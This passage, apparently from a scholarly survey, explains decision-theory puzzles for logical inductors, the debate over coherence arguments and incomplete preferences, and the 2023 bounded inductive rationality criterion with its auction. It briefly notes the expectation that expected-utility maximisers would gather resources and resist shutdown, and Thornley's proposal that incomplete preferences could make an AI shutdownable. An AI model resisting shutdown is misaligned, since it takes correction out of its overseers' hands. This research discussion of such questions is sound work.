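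| 99.9% | 36.8 | 41.8 | 46.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that almost always took the five would earn about 105 a day. On the rare days when it explored by taking the ten, it would earn about 110, because the inductor could not foresee the exploration and the price would be the same as on other days. The agent would conclude that the ten is better by 5 and switch to it. The price of "takes the five" would then collapse, and the agent would earn 10 a day. After that, exploring the five would earn only 5, which would seem to confirm that the ten is better.

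This is close to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor rewards people it expects to leave a smaller sum behind. The price follows the agent's usual behaviour, but exploration only measures the effect of departing from that behaviour for a day, so the agent cannot learn from it what it would earn by behaving differently as a rule. One could still defend the agent's choice, since on any single day the price is already fixed and the ten pays 5 more.

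Garrabrant finds the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If both start out cooperating, the opponent fails to predict the agent's random defections. These defections bring high rewards, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict this and stops cooperating too.

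An environment can also punish exploration directly. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results mostly due to Eisenstat, an agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying put. If the agent crosses in order to explore, however, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. If the agent had a proof that crossing loses 10, it would cross only to explore, so crossing would lose 10. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove in arithmetic that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. The agent can therefore prove that crossing loses 10. An agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then stop for good when it finds this proof.

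*Musings on Exploration* argues that this test is unfair, because the troll targets the agent's ability to run experiments, and a troll could target some feature of almost any method of learning by trial.

### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. The problem now includes a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a much more powerful predictor does not. The utility is

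U = A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 | b = 0)¹⁰⁰⁰,

where Q is the predictor's probability. If b is 1, the agent earns a large reward, provided the predictor is almost certain that the agent would have taken the five if b had been 0. With a perfect predictor and no exploration, the agent's possible policies earn the following:

| Action if b = 0 | Action if b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
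|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten | ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ten | five | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| five | five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| five | ten | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The agent would choose the policy in the last row if it decided before learning the bit, but it decides afterward. If b is 0, the agent cannot get the reward, so taking the ten pays 5 more. If b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done in the other case, which its current action does not affect, so taking the ten again pays 5 more. The agent therefore takes the ten either way and averages 10.

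Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping a secret. People who sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions reveal nothing when they refuse to answer a sensitive one, but each unnecessary refusal has a downside. Poker players face the same trade-off when they play one hand in a way that conceals what they hold in others.

An agent that foresaw its own behaviour would want to bind itself, or rewrite its program, before it learned the bit. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, because we cannot expect such an agent to keep following the theory we gave it. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem for an ideal Bayesian by choosing a complete policy using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, since its early prices for complicated sentences may be useless.

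The difficulty is greatest when the agent learns the bit by computing it. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* discusses a stranger who committed to a deal without knowing whether the trillionth digit of π was even. If the digit was odd, the stranger would pay the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid $10 if it was even. The digit turns out to be even, and the stranger asks for the $10. Before the computation, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average. Afterwards, the case in which it earns $100 is logically impossible. Yet few people would pay if the bet had been on the third digit, so an agent also needs to know how far back to go in its own reasoning.

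The essay proposes referring the question to an early version of the inductor and giving it thinking time proportional to the question's length. That is enough time to read "the trillionth digit of π" but not to compute the digit. In the 2016 design, however, a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the price of any other, so the early inductor must work out all its prices together to answer even one new question. The essay therefore arranges sentences on floors by length, as in a hotel. A trader carries money up from floor to floor, and its bets on each floor may depend only on prices on that floor or below. The program can then set prices one floor at a time and check that no trader overspends.

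This is not yet a working decision theory. A trader that bets on distant sentences has to wait a very long time to get its money back, so early beliefs about those sentences will inevitably be poor. Traders can also push the estimated importance of a decision to an extreme for very little money, which can make terrible choices permanent. The essay suggests that auctions would prevent this, because a trader would have to put up money to claim that a decision matters, but it doesn't work out the details.

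### Trader order read as preference

In a 2026 post, Vazquez Nuñez proposes that the five-and-ten agent is not making a mistake when it takes the five. LIA gives more weight to traders that come early in its list, and the criterion permits any order. On this reading, the order represents the agent's preferences. An agent that always takes the five strongly prefers it, and a utility function that favours the ten does not describe that agent. A designer who wants the agent to take the ten can change the order.

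*FixDT* had already raised a similar possibility, that "the beliefs may actually have preferences", and compared a trader that blocks an option to someone voting against it. The idea has some appeal for a system that only makes predictions, because such a system has no stated utility function for its behaviour to contradict.

Garrabrant's agent has a stated utility function, and its program calculates expected utility at every step. It takes the five because it has a false belief about the ten's value. If someone forced the agent in the earlier example to take the ten on eleven days, it would take the ten from then on, with the same utility function and the same list of traders. An agent that really preferred the five should keep taking it after learning that the ten is worth 1. Regular exploration also leads the agent to favour the ten in this simple problem, whatever the order of the traders.

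The proposal also excludes very little. A rich trader can hold the value of the five near zero on even days and the value of the ten near zero on odd days. Its bets will always be void, so the agent will alternate between the notes forever. A trader can enforce any other pattern of choices that an efficient program can generate in the same way, including that of the agent that gives a stranger 10 cents every day. If each such pattern counts as a preference, none of these choices can count as an error.

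A reviewer objected that the post risks recognising only revealed preferences, meaning those an observer can infer from behaviour. Vazquez Nuñez answers that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, revealed preferences are the only kind. If the agent's behaviour conflicted with its beliefs, some wealthy trader would push up the probability of taking the ten, and might eventually prevail.

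However, this safeguard never operates in the five-and-ten problem. The market correctly predicts that the agent will take the five, so a trader that bets on the ten being taken loses money. A trader with the correct value for the ten can only bet on that value conditional on the agent taking the ten, and these bets are void every day because the agent takes the five. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a companion essay, acknowledges that traders do not yet give a fully satisfying account of such built-in biases, but attributes this to a technical feature of the algorithm that it expects researchers can fix.

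## The dispute over coherence arguments about preferences (2018–2026)

If an agent's preferences are whatever its behaviour reveals, none of its choices can be a mistake. The classical theory avoids this result by requiring preferences to be coherent, and it defends the requirement with money pumps. From 2018 on, writers on AI disputed how much this defence establishes. The argument at issue has two premises and a conclusion:

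1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable agents therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion mattered because many of these writers expected an expected-utility maximiser to gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

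### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the first premise with a series of examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of them, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the other two only if it is worth less. As long as she prefers more apples to fewer, she has lost out, whichever fruit she likes better.

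The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. An administrator who spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three could save more people with the same money. An administrator who avoids such mistakes acts as if each life had a consistent price, though the choices may only narrow that price to a range. For example, an administrator who accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000 could be using any price in between.

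Yudkowsky's example for uncertain outcomes is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether such a person gets to play, and a switch between the two options is initially set to the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the person pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another cent to move it back. They have lost one or two cents compared with leaving the switch alone.

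In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these examples "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He relies on the fact that many separate mathematical results lead to expected utility, and names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.

Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing. But if a powerful AI's inconsistencies are too hard for people to find, it will still look coherent to them. Coherence then depends on the observer's abilities, much as it depends on the traders' computing time under the logical induction criterion. Yudkowsky doesn't define the observer, though.

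### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion tells us nothing about what an agent will do. For any agent, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, so no other behaviour can score higher. Even a robot that only twitches maximises this function. Shah concludes that expected utility theory describes how to act on preferences one already has, and that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences.

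This also means that an agent caught in a money pump may not be exploited. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where they started with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The agent that pays 30 cents to swap an apple for a pear, the pear for an orange, and the orange for the apple might likewise want that sequence of swaps. We could rule this out by allowing preferences only over the state of the world at a single moment. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences take this form, and adds that people care about things that such preferences leave out.

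Yudkowsky replied that training would remove such preferences, because developers who grade a system on later results penalise it for going in circles. This is plausible, but it adds a premise about how people build AI systems. A critic of the reply imagined teenagers in a play stock market who care only about making prices match their favourite numbers, so they leave easy profits everywhere. Another participant answered that these players would soon run out of money and coherent traders would then set the prices. Who is right depends on whether players who lose money have to stop trading.

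Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant, because an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Grace describes an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the assistant has separate preferences for a membership, a better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and so has a reason to change.

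The agent's designers have a similar reason to change it, and competition may favour more coherent agents. Grace expects the changes to be modest. For example, an agent indifferent to buying red balls at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of purchases. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to agents whose choices might frustrate their own preferences.

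Grace's reply works only if we can identify an agent's preferences separately from its choices. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the assistant is confused or likes complicated negotiations.

### Thornley on incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputed the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. None of the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for this premise establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem start from conditions on preferences and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

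Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but it may still have a gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. We can distinguish a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits these preferences, because the album would need the same score as the egg alone and as the egg with a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

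The usual money pump against such an agent comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang (1997). Suppose the agent owns the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg with a $1 fee, but it would rather have the egg without the fee.

| Offer | Without a policy | With Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the egg for the album | May accept | May accept |
| Swap the album for the egg, with a $1 fee | May accept | Must refuse |
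| Result if the agent accepts whatever it may | Egg, minus $1 | Album |

Thornley's policy is never to choose an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. It forbids the second swap because the agent would be paying a fee to get back the egg, when it has already turned down the egg with no fee. The agent loses nothing by refusing, since it does not prefer the egg with the fee to the album.

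Thornley argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can plan backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent likes C even less. Because its preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would have taken A.

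In his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) offers what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence (the condition that people break in the Allais paradox), and a less compelling one for continuity. But Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness. If the policy defeats the money pump for completeness, the other conditions lose their support too.

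Thornley suggests that training an AI to have incomplete preferences could help ensure that it lets people shut it down. But Thornley does not conclude that future AI systems will have incomplete preferences, or that systems with them would be safe. Developers might still train systems that maximise expected utility.

### Foresight, memory and missed gains

Shah replied that an informal summary of a theorem cannot list every assumption, and that the 2018 post had already made the same criticism without naming completeness. Both sides agree that money pumps alone do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility.

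A more practical objection is that real agents do not know which trades are coming. Suppose an agent has no preference among an egg, an album and a painting, and swaps the egg for the album and the album for the painting. The painting then burns, and the insurer offers to replace it with the egg or the album for a $1 fee. With the fee, either option is worse than something the agent gave up, so it cannot follow Thornley's policy. But an agent that gives all three items the same utility can end up in the same position. The loss comes from the surprise, so it doesn't show that the gaps are a problem.

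The policy also requires no foresight if the agent can always keep what it has. The agent may keep its current holding as long as nothing it has passed up is better. It may also switch to something strictly better, because anything better than the new item would also have been better than the old one. But the agent has to remember every option it has passed up, whereas an agent with a utility function only has to compare the current offer with what it holds. Critics who call the policy coherence with extra steps are right that it requires this additional memory.

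Gaps in preferences may also cause an agent to miss gains. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth compared an agent with such gaps to a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. The committee can avoid dominated trades without acting like a single maximiser. A market is similar, because people trade only when both sides agree, and the market as a whole need not maximise any one utility function.

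Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members would often do better to give up their vetoes in advance. Suppose two kinds of trade are equally likely to come up. One gives the first member 3 points and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If each member vetoes the trades that hurt it, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept both kinds, each expects to gain 1 point per trade, and the committee acts as if it maximised the sum of their scores. The agreement requires members to estimate which trades will come up and to keep their promises afterwards.

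Sami Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule by which an agent with incomplete preferences chooses between complete plans, and proved that the rule avoids dominated outcomes when the agent knows its possible choices in advance. Petersen also argued that avoiding losses has only a limited tendency to make such an agent gradually behave as if its preferences were complete. An agent can therefore profit from completing its preferences, but it does not have to do so to avoid a sure loss.

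Independence also remains in dispute. *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 essay, argues that agents can drop this condition without becoming exploitable. In the switch example, a person who moves the switch before the coin toss and then leaves it there pays one cent for a gamble they wanted, but they must stick to a plan they would no longer choose after the toss. Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against this practice, known as resolute choice. Thornley's policy is less demanding because it applies only when the agent's preferences leave the choice open.

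The same month, Adam Elga and Gustafsson argued in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, a money pump exists for any agent that cares both what the odds of a bet are and whether it knows them.

### Lipman's impossible worlds

These arguments mostly assume that an agent can work out what follows from what it knows. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, dropped this assumption without using bookies or traders. In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not a 1, a logically omniscient person would take the box. Lipman infers that someone who takes the $100 instead thinks the digit might be a 1, and represents their choice using an imaginary world in which it is.

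Lipman starts from the agent's preferences after each set of information it might receive. Two sets are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible worlds. Ordinary expected utility theory requires the agent to have the same preferences after receiving either of two equivalent sets. Lipman drops this requirement and uses the agent's preferences to infer which equivalences it recognises. If adding a second set to a first does not change the agent's preferences, then the agent already learns at least as much from the first set as from the second.

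Lipman proves that we can add impossible worlds that match the equivalences the agent recognises if and only if this "tells at least as much" relation meets two conditions. First, it must be transitive. Second, one set of information must tell the agent at least as much as another set exactly when it tells the agent at least as much as each statement in that other set. Under mild technical conditions, the agent then maximises expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

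Lipman acknowledges that transitivity excludes agents with a fixed amount of time to think. Such an agent may have time to deduce B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. The other condition excludes an agent that recognises each of two facts but has not combined them, like the person in Hacking's example.

An agent also satisfies the conditions even if it recognises no logical equivalences except that between a set of information and itself. Lipman's theory therefore describes logical mistakes precisely but, unlike the logical induction criterion, does not require an agent to learn from them.

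### What a trader criterion for preferences would need

The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book condition by limiting the bookies. We could try to weaken the ban on money pumps in the same way. The table sketches such a criterion, which none of the writers above proposed.

| Ingredient | Logical induction | Possible counterpart for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | A daily price for each sentence | A daily exchange rate between any two goods |
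| Traders | All that run in polynomial time | The same |
| Measure of loss | Dollars | A good that the agent always wants more of |
| Limit on risk | Bounded losses in every plausible world | Bounded debts in every good |
| Settlement | The deductive process | Unclear |

The first four ingredients are fairly easy to supply. Suppose Alice will buy or sell oranges for 4 apples each every morning and 2 apples each every evening. A trader sells her an orange each morning for 4 apples and buys it back each evening for 2. The trader never risks more than one orange and gains 730 apples a year, so Alice fails the test.

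In the debate with Thornley, Shah proved a simple theorem about an agent that states how much it would pay to switch from any situation to any other. If nobody can make money by taking the agent through a series of switches that ends where it began, its strict preferences contain no cycles of three situations. But the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent that quotes a number for every switch has no gaps in its preferences.

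We could allow for gaps by letting Alice quote two rates. For example, she might give at most 2 apples for an orange but demand at least 4 to give one up. No trader could profit from the difference. But if the criterion allows gaps of any size, Alice can satisfy it by refusing every trade, so it would also have to count the gains she misses.

### What settles a trade

Even the case with the two rates is not clearly exploitation, because Alice may like having an orange on the table during the day. She is then renting it for 2 apples, and the trader is providing a service. We could treat an orange in the morning and an orange in the evening as different goods, but if we distinguish goods finely enough, Alice never trades the same good twice and no money pump is possible. This is Shah's objection, stated in terms of trades.

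A logical inductor's trades do not have this problem. A price gap between φ and not-not-φ is a mistake whatever the reasoner wants, and the deductive process lists theorems, which settles the bets on them.

Alice's preferences have no such list. If she always trades at 4 apples per orange, her rate is consistent, and no later event can show that an orange was worth only 2 apples to her. A trader who thinks her rate is wrong can accumulate apples or oranges but can never profit from that opinion.

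Abram Demski removed a different obstacle in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). In the usual theory, a utility function scores complete possible worlds, and the value of an event is an average over the worlds in which it happens. Demski argues that an agent can value events directly, as in a theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. If A and B cannot both happen, the agent's probabilities P and values V must satisfy

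V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a rainy picnic has probability 10% and value 2, and a dry picnic has probability 30% and value 10. The value of a picnic must then be (0.2 + 3) / 0.4 = 8. The agent can check this without describing a complete world.

Demski's approach also allows preferences that no program can compute from a complete history. For example, an agent may want someone to press a button at some point in an endless future. A program that reads the history day by day can never confirm that nobody will press it, so it can never output a score for a history in which nobody does. But the agent can still assign a low value to the event "nobody ever presses the button".

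Efficient traders could enforce Demski's equation. Suppose a share in an event pays the event's value in dollars if it happens. If the agent values a picnic at 9 instead of 8, a share in "picnic" costs $3.60, while shares in "rainy picnic" and "dry picnic" cost $0.20 and $3. A trader who sells the agent the first share and buys the other two keeps 40 cents however much the picnic turns out to be worth. But an agent that values a rainy picnic at 10, a dry one at 2 and a picnic in general at 4 also satisfies the equation. Showing that these values are wrong would require a report of what each picnic was worth.

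The agent's own later judgment could provide that report. Alice could say each evening how much she had enjoyed the orange, and her answer could settle the morning's trade. But an agent that controls the report can make any quote correct by repeating it in the evening. If the agent's tastes have changed during the day, the report cannot show that the morning's quote was a mistake.

A reward from outside the agent, such as money or a score set by a developer, would settle trades as firmly as a list of theorems does. The agent's quotes would then be predictions of that reward, and a trader could profit from any systematic error in them. A criterion for choices, published in 2023, relies on such rewards. It can show that an agent is bad at earning the reward, but not whether the agent's preferences are coherent or whether the reward measures anything the agent wants.

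## Bounded inductive rationality: a criterion for choices (2023)

A reward from outside the agent can settle bets about its choices, but only for the action it takes. A trader with a false belief about any other action can therefore forever mislead an agent that relies on a logical inductor. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion that applies directly to choices and uses only the rewards the agent receives. An agent that meets it is called a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Roughly, a BRIA must not expect more reward than it gets, and it must keep testing any efficient method that keeps predicting higher rewards. It may keep rejecting such a method only if the method does badly in those tests.

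### Options, promises and rewards

In each round t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The options may differ from round to round and may depend on earlier choices. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

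Before each reward, the agent states an estimate eₜ of how much it will get. The criterion compares the agent with a list of programs called hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a predicted reward for choosing it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compared hypotheses to ten people advising a chess player. One might recommend a knight move and predict that it will earn 0.6 points.

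The list can contain any hypotheses the designer wants the agent to consider, such as all programs of up to 8 megabytes. Most of the theorems use all programs that run within some time limit, such as a fixed multiple of t² steps in round t.

### The two conditions

An agent does not overestimate if the average gap between its estimates and its rewards is zero or less in the limit:

(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 as T → ∞,

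where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. For any margin, such as 0.01, there must be a round after which the average gap stays below it. This condition alone does not restrict the agent's choices, because an agent that always estimates zero meets it whatever it does.

The testing condition, which the paper calls coverage, prevents this. Let hₜ be the reward that hypothesis h promises in round t. The agent rejects h in that round if hₜ is greater than eₜ. If it rejects h in infinitely many rounds, it must also have tested h, which means that it chose the option h recommended in some set M of rounds. The record of h up to round T is

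ℓ(T) = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in M up to T.

Over the rounds in which the agent rejects h, this record must fall towards minus infinity. For example, if h always promises 0.9 and each test yields a reward of 0.2, the record falls by 0.7 per test, and the agent may keep rejecting h as long as it keeps testing h occasionally. If each test yields 0.9, the record stays at zero, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting h, which means its own estimate must rise to at least 0.9.

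An agent that always estimates 1 meets the testing condition without any tests, since no hypothesis can promise more. But it overestimates unless it earns 1 on average. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate at least as much as any hypothesis with a good record promises, and to earn what it estimates on average.

In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 note and promises its true value of 1 is always accurate. A BRIA therefore chooses the $10 note in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that values the note at 0 cannot prevent this, because a low promise never counts against an option.

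Oesterheld and colleagues also explain why hypotheses have to make promises. A simpler agent could test several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward, but its tests might be biased. Suppose the agent's reward is the number it picks, and it chooses between 0.1 and 0.4 in some rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in others. If it tests "take the larger number" only in the low rounds and "take the smaller number" only in the high rounds, the first policy averages 0.4 and the second averages 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. A hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.4 in the low rounds and 0.9 in the high ones, and it will keep its promises in whichever rounds the agent tests it.

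### A digit of π or a sure payment

In the paper's first example, the agent chooses in round t between the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, which pays 1 or 0, and a sure payment xₜ. Under classical decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which soon becomes infeasible. If nobody can predict the digits better than chance in the time available, the agent should take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the payment when xₜ is above 0.5.

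Suppose the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that always takes the payment averages 0.5, and so does one that always takes the digit. The sensible policy is to take the digit when the payment is 0.3 and the payment when it is 0.7, which averages 0.6. We can derive this policy from the two conditions by adding hypotheses one at a time.

One hypothesis always recommends taking the payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its record is always zero, so from some round on, the agent's estimate is at least xₜ. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can still do by always taking the payment.

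Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Each test pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises without limit, provided the agent cannot pick test rounds in which the digit is 0. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 when the payment is 0.3, and at least 0.7 when the payment is 0.7, so the agent must earn at least 0.595 on average. Further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum to 0.6, which the agent can reach only by following the sensible policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

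### An offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

In the other example, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that knew everything that follows from its own program would face a contradiction. If it knew it would take the sure option, it would know that the other option was worth 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, it would know that this option was worth nothing and take the sure one.

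A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it never needs to know what reward the refused option would have given. The agent gets 0.5 whenever it takes the sure option and zero whenever it takes the other. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.5 has a record of exactly zero, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If a hypothesis promises 1 from the other option, its record falls by 1 at every test.

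### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

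Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and another always pays 0.2. An honest hypothesis recommends the better option and promises 0.6, while a boastful one recommends the worse option and promises 0.9. Each starts with 1 unit of money:

| Round | Honest bid | Boastful bid | Reward | Honest wealth afterwards | Boastful wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
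| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Without more money, the boastful hypothesis would never win again. But a good hypothesis could also lose its money through bad luck, so the auction pays every hypothesis a small allowance each round. Once the boastful hypothesis has saved slightly more than 0.6, it wins again, loses about 0.4, and has to start saving again. The agent therefore never stops exploring, though it explores more and more rarely, and it doesn't need random numbers to explore.

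Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, while the average amount paid out per round must shrink to zero. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n.

The agent does not overestimate in the long run because its hypotheses can bid only the money in their accounts. Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards and leaves as winning bids, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance. Over 10,000 rounds, the total allowance is at most about 16.1, the product of the sum of 1/n (about 9.79) and the sum of 1/i² over the whole list (about 1.645). Since the winning bids are the agent's estimates, it overestimates by at most about 16.1 in total, or 0.0016 a round. After a million rounds, the limit is 23.7 in total, or 0.000024 a round.

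These figures hold for any options and rewards, but they measure only how far the agent's estimates exceed its rewards. An agent that expects 0.2 and gets 0.2 does not overestimate, even if it could have gotten 0.6.

The argument for the testing condition also uses the accounts. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it can only have lost the auction because it had less than 1 unit of money. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount, because its allowances add up to infinity. It can only lose money in rounds it wins, which are its tests, so its record falls towards minus infinity, as the condition requires.

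### How long a good hypothesis may wait

The testing condition has no deadline, and neither condition depends on what happens in any finite set of rounds. An agent can therefore choose the worst option for a million rounds and still be a BRIA.

The auction does give some dates, but most of them are useless. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses money. Once its allowances add up to 1, it can always bid its full promise, and the agent never rejects it again. With the paper's example of an allowance, the wait depends on its place in the list:

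| Place in the list | Rounds until allowances reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | about 5 million |
| 5 | about 40 billion |
| 10 | about 10⁴³ |

A hypothesis can win sooner if its rivals bid low. If the current winner bids only 0.5, the fifth hypothesis can outbid it after about 150,000 rounds. A hypothesis with irregular results may have to wait longer, because an unlucky run can use up its money.

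A designer can shorten these waits by giving larger allowances. If hypothesis i receives 1/(√n·i²) in round n, the tenth hypothesis has a full unit after about 2,600 rounds, and the allowances still meet both requirements. But the limit on total overestimation after 10,000 rounds rises from 16 to about 327, or 0.033 a round. Oesterheld described this trade-off to Filan, in which larger allowances help a good hypothesis win sooner but also fund more tests of bad ones.

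### Computing cost

The auction needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses themselves. If every hypothesis runs in about t² steps, the agent needs about t²·q(t), where q must grow without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly. In each round, the agent runs a finite number of hypotheses, gradually adding new ones, and picks the highest bid. LIA, by contrast, has to search for prices that suit the combined orders of all its traders.

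The agent saves computing steps by adding hypotheses to the auction slowly, so few take part even after many rounds. If their number grew like the logarithm of the logarithm of the round number, there would be only about three after a billion rounds.

A BRIA that often has at least two options and an estimate below 1 cannot run within the same time limit as all the hypotheses it has to consider. If it could, a hypothesis could run the agent's own program to find which option the agent was about to choose, then recommend a different one with a promise of 1. The agent would violate the testing condition because it would never choose what this hypothesis recommends, and so never test it, even though the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds.

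### Guaranteed and pseudorandom payoffs

If a fast program can identify in each round an option with a reward of at least some known amount, a BRIA's average reward is at least that amount in the limit. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises the known amount. The reward is never lower than promised, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this theorem as protection against money pumps. If an agent can guarantee itself a reward of 0.5 in each round by refusing all trades, its long-run average reward will be at least 0.5, whatever trades others offer.

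This protection limits an exploiter's average gain, but not the total. In the auction above, someone who profits from the worse option could gain 0.4 each time the agent tests the boastful hypothesis. Because these tests never end, the total gain would grow without limit, although ever more slowly. A logical inductor gives stronger protection, because an efficient trader with bounded losses can gain only a finite amount from it.

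A similar theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but unpredictable, like the digits of π. The paper counts payoffs as random with a given mean if no program within a certain time limit can select in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from that mean. If an option's payoffs are random in this sense, a BRIA earns at least their mean on average. The payoffs have to be unpredictable to the agent, not just to the hypotheses, given the computing power each has. Otherwise the agent could test the option only when it was about to pay badly, which would give a good hypothesis a bad record.

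The same result holds with probability 1 for lotteries that are truly random and independent. So a BRIA learns to value a lottery at its expected payoff, although neither of the two conditions is defined in terms of expected utility.

### The comparison with regret

An established alternative, from research on "bandit" problems, is to require low regret, meaning that the learner's average reward must approach that of the best rule in a fixed comparison class. To calculate regret, one must specify what each rule would have earned, including in rounds where it would have chosen differently from the learner.

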